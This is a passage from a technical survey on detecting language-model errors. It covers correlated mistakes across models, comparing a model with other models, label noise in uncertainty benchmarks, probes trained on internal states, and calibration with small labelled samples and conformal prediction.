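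*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by performance and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more capable bands made more similar mistakes, and this trend can't come simply from companies releasing several versions of one model, since models from the same developer weren't compared.

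The trend might arise even if the models haven't learned more of the same falsehoods. Better models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their remaining errors may come from misleading questions, which lead every model towards the same wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also contribute, because two models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing an error. This happens more often with accurate models.

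Limited evidence suggests that newer models also share errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in the finance study described earlier. Ding also compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. In the two smaller size classes, the GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance. The check was exploratory and used few questions, so it can't show whether the largest models differ.

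### Voting and warning

A group of models can help spot errors even if its majority vote is no more accurate than its best member. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The vote beat the group's most accurate member in only 10% of groups, or 19% when Kim chose the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. Yet in every group, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right.

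A vote gets such a question right only if both of the other models are right, but one model disagreeing is enough for a warning. In the study of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about five-sixths of the best model's errors, some other model disagreed with it and had the right answer. But weaker models also disagree with the best model on many questions that it gets right.

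### Changing the temperature or changing the model

Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied, without requiring a second model. But it can't change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.95 and the right one 0.05. At temperature 2, the probabilities become 0.81 and 0.19, and the wrong answer remains more likely however high the temperature goes.

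Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that raising the temperature also makes models produce invalid or nonsensical text before their answers become varied enough. In their example of low variety, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

In *Stochastic Sampling is Epistemically Shallow*, Izhar Ali (2026) compared 100 runs of one model at temperature 1 with single runs of 24 models at temperature 0. Ali looked for groups of related questions on which results change together. For example, a model with gaps in chemistry might fail several chemistry questions that other models get right. Repeated runs of one model showed at most one such pattern above random noise, across five model families and three benchmarks. The 24 models showed four. Ali also ran 500 simulations with the same question difficulties but no other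 structure, and none showed more than one pattern.

We would expect this if samples are independent draws from fixed probabilities, because every run has the same gaps. Ali notes that sampling still gives accurate uncertainty estimates for individual questions. The result shows that different models vary in ways that one model's samples don't, but it doesn't measure how many more errors a user would catch by comparing models.

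Adding noise to a model's weights is a compromise between sampling and using another model. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing a model with noisy copies of itself improved error detection only sometimes, and less overall than comparing it with models from other companies. Ensembles trained from one base model have a similar weakness because their members share that model's errors.

### Choosing the second model

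A second model should be accurate enough that its disagreements mean something, but should not share too many of the main model's errors. Suppose the main model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and we flag an answer whenever a second model disagrees:

| Second model | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Error rate when they disagree | Error rate when they agree | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
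| Similar accuracy | 6 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 55% | 4.5% | 0.77 |
| Weaker | 8 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 18% | 3.6% | 0.70 |

The weaker model repeats fewer of the main model's errors, so its agreement is slightly better evidence that an answer is right. But most of its disagreements are its own mistakes, so a reviewer would have to check 44 answers to find eight errors, compared with 11 to find six.

Hamidieh and colleagues saw this problem in some of their results. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on grade-school maths, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. The problem also affects the common practice of using one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues used the answers of the most accurate model from each company on HELM, and from each base architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, as the answer key. The grader overrated less accurate models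 because it accepted errors it shared with them, and underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

A second model can help even if it is smaller than the one being checked. On TriviaQA, Mistral 7B's AUROC improved even when the only other model was less than half its size, though larger models helped more. Comparing Qwen2.5-32B with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also improved its scores. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with classifiers trained on labelled answers from Qwen2.5-7B, using the internal states of both Qwen2.5-7B and a second model. On self-consistent errors, AUROC was 0.825 with Qwen2.5-7B alone, 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama added, and 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama instead. These classifiers use more information than whether the answers match, so the figures don't show how well simple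 disagreement would work.

Choosing a model from another company is a sensible default, but it may reduce shared errors only slightly. Among 15 recent models, Josef Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within company families and 0.46 between them on a mix of tasks. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Different companies may also offer the same model under different names. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

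Someone with correctness labels for a sample of questions can measure directly how much the models' errors overlap, but has to separate that overlap from accuracy. In Donghwan Kim's data, the accuracy of a group's members explained 92% of the variation in how often one member was right and another wrong, so picking the models that differ most would mostly mean picking weak ones. Among groups of similar accuracy, those whose members failed together more often gained less from voting, though the effect was modest. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Junade Ali (2026) found something similar for pairs of models. The plain correlation between their results explained at most 9% of the variation in how much combining them helped. A version adjusted for accuracy explained 67% on SuperGPQA, the dataset to which Ali fitted a formula for predicting the gain.

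Most of the benefit comes from the first few models. Hamidieh and colleagues found that one other model was enough to improve on within-model dissimilarity for Mistral 7B, and that adding a second usually brought the largest further gain. On a single graphics processor, ten samples from one model took 244 seconds, while two from each of five models took 392 because each model had to load separately. With five processors, the five-model comparison took 78 seconds, though splitting one model's ten samples among five processors would also save time. Users of hosted models avoid the loading time, but they pay each provider's price and must send the question to more than one company, which may rule out the comparison for confidential material.

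## What do labels add, and how can an estimate be checked?

Correctness labels can show how often the answers a model gives consistently are true, which further sampling can't. About a hundred labels are enough to turn agreement into a rough probability or to combine several scores into a better one. But labels can be wrong, and the results hold only for questions like the labelled ones.

### The clustering critique

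Chen and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that most uncertainty methods for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers, and the eigenvalue score uses the math of spectral clustering, a standard way to find groups in a network. A clustering algorithm can measure how tightly points group together, but its output doesn't show whether a group corresponds to anything real.

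Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), because answers with high and low P(True) occupy different regions of the model's internal state. This evidence is weak, since any score computed from the model's internal state could separate the states this way, even one that tracked the truth perfectly. Chen and colleagues exempt token probabilities, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels from the argument.

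They make three main criticisms. The scores depend on settings such as temperature, they reward consistency whether or not the answer is true, and the labels that researchers test them against are unreliable. To show how much the choice of method matters, they point to the low overlap, mentioned earlier, between the questions that semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B. Their full comparison also includes P(True). The table gives Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which is lower than the share of each list that the two have in common. The bottom row gives the value expected for random lists:

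| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue score | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Eigenvalue score and P(True) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two random lists | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Two methods can have low overlap even when both are informative. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and both methods rank every wrong answer as more uncertain than every right one. Each method's top 100 then contains only wrong answers. If the methods order the wrong answers independently, their top 100 lists will share about 33 answers, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.20.

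Two weaker methods might each place 60 wrong answers in their top 100. Their lists would share about 14 answers, for a similarity of 0.08. Each list would still contain twice as many errors as a random one, and a reviewer who checked both would find about 108 errors in 186 answers. Low overlap would be more worrying if only 100 answers were wrong, because two perfect methods would then pick the same 100.

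Critics are right that consistency checks miss self-consistent errors, but these checks can still catch other errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model repeats 80 of those in every sample. If refusing the 200 most uncertain answers removes 100 of the other 120 errors, the error rate falls from 20% to 12.5%. Of the 100 errors that remain, 80 are ones the model gives confidently. That may be good enough for an editor but unacceptable in a clinic.

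Chen and colleagues consider the objection that an uncertainty score should measure what the model believes, so a confident error shows a flaw in the model, not the score. They agree that measuring belief is useful for research, but reply that people deploy these scores to catch errors. They also argue that a good AUROC can come mostly from easy cases. They would prefer researchers to report the share of errors a method catches when it flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This is a demanding test for safety-critical uses, and it requires thousands of labelled correct answers, since even 1,000 would allow less than one false alarm. They also ask researchers to report results across a range of settings instead of only the best one, which would be useful for any application.

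### When the labels are wrong

Labels based on word overlap with a reference answer can be wrong in both directions. A common measure of overlap, ROUGE-L, doubles the number of words that appear in both texts in the same order, then divides by the total number of words in the two. With the usual threshold of 0.3, it gives these labels:

| Reference | Answer | Overlap | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
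| Paris | Paris | 1.00 | Right |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | Wrong |
| 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1999 | 0.67 | Right |

Both of the lower labels are wrong. Reducing the threshold to 0.2 would correct the Paris label, and raising it to 0.7 would correct the date label, but no single threshold corrects both.

Such mistakes can change which method looks best. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed answers by LLaMA 2 13B to questions about a given text. Changing only the threshold moved eccentricity, a score based on similarity between samples, between the top and the bottom of the ranking.

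*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labels from word overlap with labels from GPT-4o mini acting as a judge. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B, in a 2024 version, on real Google searches:

| Score | Word-overlap labels | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (how many dimensions the internal state spreads over) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (spread of the samples' internal states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
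| Perplexity (based on average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first among the four. Perplexity's AUROC drops by 31% relative to its original value. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower AUROC. The effect varies between models. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, semantic entropy's AUROC was higher with the judge (0.832 compared with 0.769).

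Three people checked 200 of the Mistral answers. They confirmed 74% of the errors the judge marked, but only 40% of those word overlap marked. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and word overlap disagreed, so these rates don't apply to answers in general.

If labelling mistakes are random, they hide differences between methods but don't favour any of them. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that are each wrong with probability p:

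measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

Liu and colleagues note that automatic judging is sometimes only 85% accurate, so p = 0.15. Two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would then have measured AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.64, which are closer together but in the same order. The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. If only 10% of answers are wrong, most of the answers the same judge labels as wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.61.

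Labelling mistakes that depend on the answer are more harmful. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC is biased when the same factor affects both the uncertainty score and the labelling mistakes. Their main example is answer length. A long answer usually has a low total probability and tends to overlap less with a short reference. A score based on total probability therefore gives high uncertainty to the same answers that are wrongly marked incorrect for low word overlap.

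Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each are right. Length is unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5. Now suppose the labelling method marks 10 of the 25 correct long answers as wrong. The answers labelled wrong then include 35 long and 25 short ones, and those labelled right include 15 long and 25 short ones. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.60, and any score that grows with length gets a similar advantage.

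Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, using four models from 2023 and 2024. Answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or similar measures, but it ranked last when the labels came from language-model judges. Those judges agreed with people more than the other labelling methods did, based on 450 answers that were each checked by four people.

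Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing labels that favour it. Using the average over several judges as the reference, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that perplexity was among the top three methods 12.5% of the time. When they picked the most favourable way to label the answers, that rose to 44%. The share for answer length, another of the methods, rose from 31% to 56%.

Language-model judges may rate their own answers, or those of similar models, more favorably. A model that both computes the uncertainty score and judges the answers can also make the same mistake in both steps. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that, with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04. Averaging over four different judges roughly halved it. Santilli and colleagues advise checking a judge against human ratings before using it on a new task.

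Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code with tests. Liu and colleagues also suggest using multiple-choice questions. They treat each option as if the model had written it, then test whether the correct option gets higher confidence than the others. These labels are as accurate as the answer key, but test writers make up the incorrect options, which may differ from the mistakes a model would make by itself.

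### Training an estimator on labels

Labels can also be used to train an estimator. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal state, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A probe needs only one answer per question, but the user needs access to the network, which providers of closed models rarely give.

Tan and colleagues trained probes on trivia or on science questions, then tested them on both. For errors that varied between samples, the average AUROC over four 2024 models was 0.91 on the kind of question the probe was trained on and 0.89 on the other kind. For self-consistent errors, it fell further, from 0.81 to 0.75.

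Trivia and school science are fairly similar, and probes can do much worse when the test data differ more from the training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for probes that separate true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, as long as the test data resemble the training data. But a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually rated false statements as more truthful than true ones. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together scored well on every kind. Labels from varied sources may therefore be more useful than a larger set from one source.

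Users without access to the network can train a classifier on several uncertainty scores instead. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) tested this approach on short answers, long answers and code from four models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores they combined included semantic entropy, agreement between sampled answers, token probabilities and stated confidence.

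Chauhan and colleagues found that the best combined score had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 model-dataset pairs. They chose the best single score with hindsight, which no user could do, but the combined result they report is also the best of four methods. Combining scores helped with as few as 100 labelled answers, and the simplest methods often stopped improving after 100 to 200. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score, as the best compromise between accuracy and stability. Someone who has labels to choose the best single score can use the same labels to train the combination.

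The size of the gain depends on which scores are available. The table averages the AUROCs that Chauhan and colleagues report for four models on five sets of short-answer questions:

| Scores available | Best single score | Best combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Scores that need no token probabilities | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| All scores | 0.788 | 0.819 |

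Combining scores based on token probabilities adds little, probably because they all measure much the same thing. Chauhan and colleagues describe combinations that need no token probabilities as nearly as effective as the full set. These combinations improve on their best single score by about as much as the full set does, but on average they only equal the best single score of any kind.

They then trained the combined score on one dataset and tested it on another of the same type, such as two sets of mathematics problems. It still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases and never lost more than 0.03 in AUROC. They didn't test whether a score trained on mathematics works for trivia, or whether one trained on GPT-4o's answers works for Gemini's.

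The labels in these experiments came from test cases for code and from Gemini 2.5 Flash for everything else. Two people checked 400 of the short-answer labels. They agreed with Gemini on 98.8% and 96.2% of them, and with each other on 97.5%. A good model judge can therefore be about as reliable as a person on short answers when it has a reference answer.

### Learning from semantic entropy instead of labels

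Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a probe without any correctness labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question, and save its internal state at one point in its most probable answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and calculate their semantic entropy.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then find the cut-off that best divides the entropies into a high and a low group.
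4. Train a logistic regression to predict the group from the internal state.

After training, the probe can estimate from a single answer whether ten samples would have disagreed. It can also do this from the model's internal state just before it starts to answer, so a system could refuse a question without generating anything.

Kossen and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. To check whether the probes respond to the model's uncertainty, they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained without such passages. But some of the high scores may have come from probes recognising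 the type of question, because one dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which usually have low entropy since few answers are possible.

On familiar kinds of question, the entropy probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels. On new kinds of question, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its internal state than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. A probe trained on correctness might also learn which topics in the training questions the model is bad at, which would not help on new kinds of question.

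The entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and they inherit its weaknesses. When a model repeats one wrong answer in every sample, the entropy is zero, so the probe learns to rate that internal state as certain. It also learns to rate a question with several right answers as uncertain. The temperature and the test for matching answers affect the probe too, because they change the entropies it learns from. A probe that predicted entropy more accurately would reproduce these faults more closely. The advantage of a probe is that it replaces ten extra samples with one small calculation.

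### What a few hundred labels can do

Suppose someone samples ten answers to each of many history questions and picks 100 at random from those with an agreement of at least 0.9. An expert finds that 80 of the 100 majority answers are right. The best estimate is that 80% of such answers are right, but another 100 would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

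[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of labels, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. If 320 of 400 were right, it would run from 76% to 84%, so four times as many labels roughly halve the range.

Even the wider range is useful, because it shows that an agreement of 0.9 or more does not mean a 90% chance of being right on these questions. But 80% is the accuracy of the whole group. The 20 wrong answers had the same high agreement as the 80 right ones, and we can't use the labels to tell whether a new answer is right.

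A curve or classifier can extend this to every level of agreement. Bhattacharjya and colleagues did this for questions about a given text, with answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained on half the data and tested on the other half:

| Estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.272 | 0.72 |
| Token probability, trained on labels | 0.074 | 0.73 |
| Average similarity to other samples | 0.272 | 0.83 |
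| All similarities between samples, trained on labels | 0.041 | 0.91 |

Training on token probability alone made the estimates far better calibrated but hardly changed the ranking. The classifier trained on similarities also ranked answers better, because it could use all the similarities rather than only their average. However, as with the summaries, the labels came from word overlap. Even when the classifier chose the best answer to each question, only 37% counted as right, which is suspiciously low for a 70-billion-parameter model that was given the text. The classifier may partly have learned which answers pass the overlap test.

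Labels can also set the point below which a system refuses to answer. Suppose the expert labels 100 answers at each of three levels of agreement:

| Agreement | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 60 of 100 | 50–69% |
| 0.5 or less | 35 of 100 | 26–45% |

A user who can accept 25% errors would accept answers only at the top level, where the estimated error rate is 20%. But the true rate could be as high as 29%, so this user should label more answers before relying on the cut-off. Stricter limits require even more labels. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, the user would have to check at least 59 of them and find no errors.

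Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. The system outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 99 labelled questions, one version works like this:

1. For each labelled question, calculate 1 minus the share of samples that gave the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, include every answer whose own result is no higher than the cut-off.

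If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every answer that at least 20% of the samples gave. When ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 among three answers, the set contains the first two. If the right answer is often missing from all the samples, the cut-off rises to 1, and the set must include every possible answer, even those no sample gave.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose comparing uncertainty methods by the size of the sets they need for the same coverage. A method that gives high confidence to wrong answers will need larger sets. This is a good test because it relates the score to the truth, but coverage is guaranteed only on average over questions. A system with 90% coverage can miss the right answer on 10% of questions, and those could include all of its self-consistent errors. The sets have to grow only if such errors are common enough to push coverage below the target.

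### When the questions change

All of these uses of labels assume that new questions come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and it shows high agreement on 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 48 right and 12 wrong answers have high agreement, so a high-agreement answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the questions get harder and only 20% of the model's answers are right, but the agreement rates stay the same, then 16 right and 24 wrong answers have high agreement, and the chance falls to 40%.

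The AUROC stays the same in this example because agreement is still distributed the same way among right answers and among wrong ones. The ranking is therefore as good as before, but the probability, the refusal threshold and the conformal guarantee all fail. If the model also repeats its mistakes more often on the new questions, the ranking will get worse too.

*HalluScan* (2026) shows how badly a threshold can transfer from one type of question to another. In its tests, 93% of answers to scientific questions were wrong, compared with 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. The thresholds were scored with F1, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. Those tuned on questions with high error rates scored 0.06 on the common-sense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05.

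Probes have the same weakness. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains them on the internal state of one model as it reads answers written by other models. The probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on a new set of question-answering tasks, but did worse on dialogue and summaries. The paper warns that even where the ranking transfers, users must set a new threshold if their error rate differs from that of the training data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also cautions against assuming that one detector will work in every field.

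A small new sample can reveal such a change. If an expert checks 100 high-agreement answers to the harder questions and finds 40 right, the interval is 31–50%, well below the old figure of 80%. The check is worth repeating after changing the model, prompt or temperature, since each can alter how often wrong answers agree. For the question about the road from Sweden to Finland, the relevant labels would come from other obscure questions about transport history, and someone would first have to find the answers in the archives.
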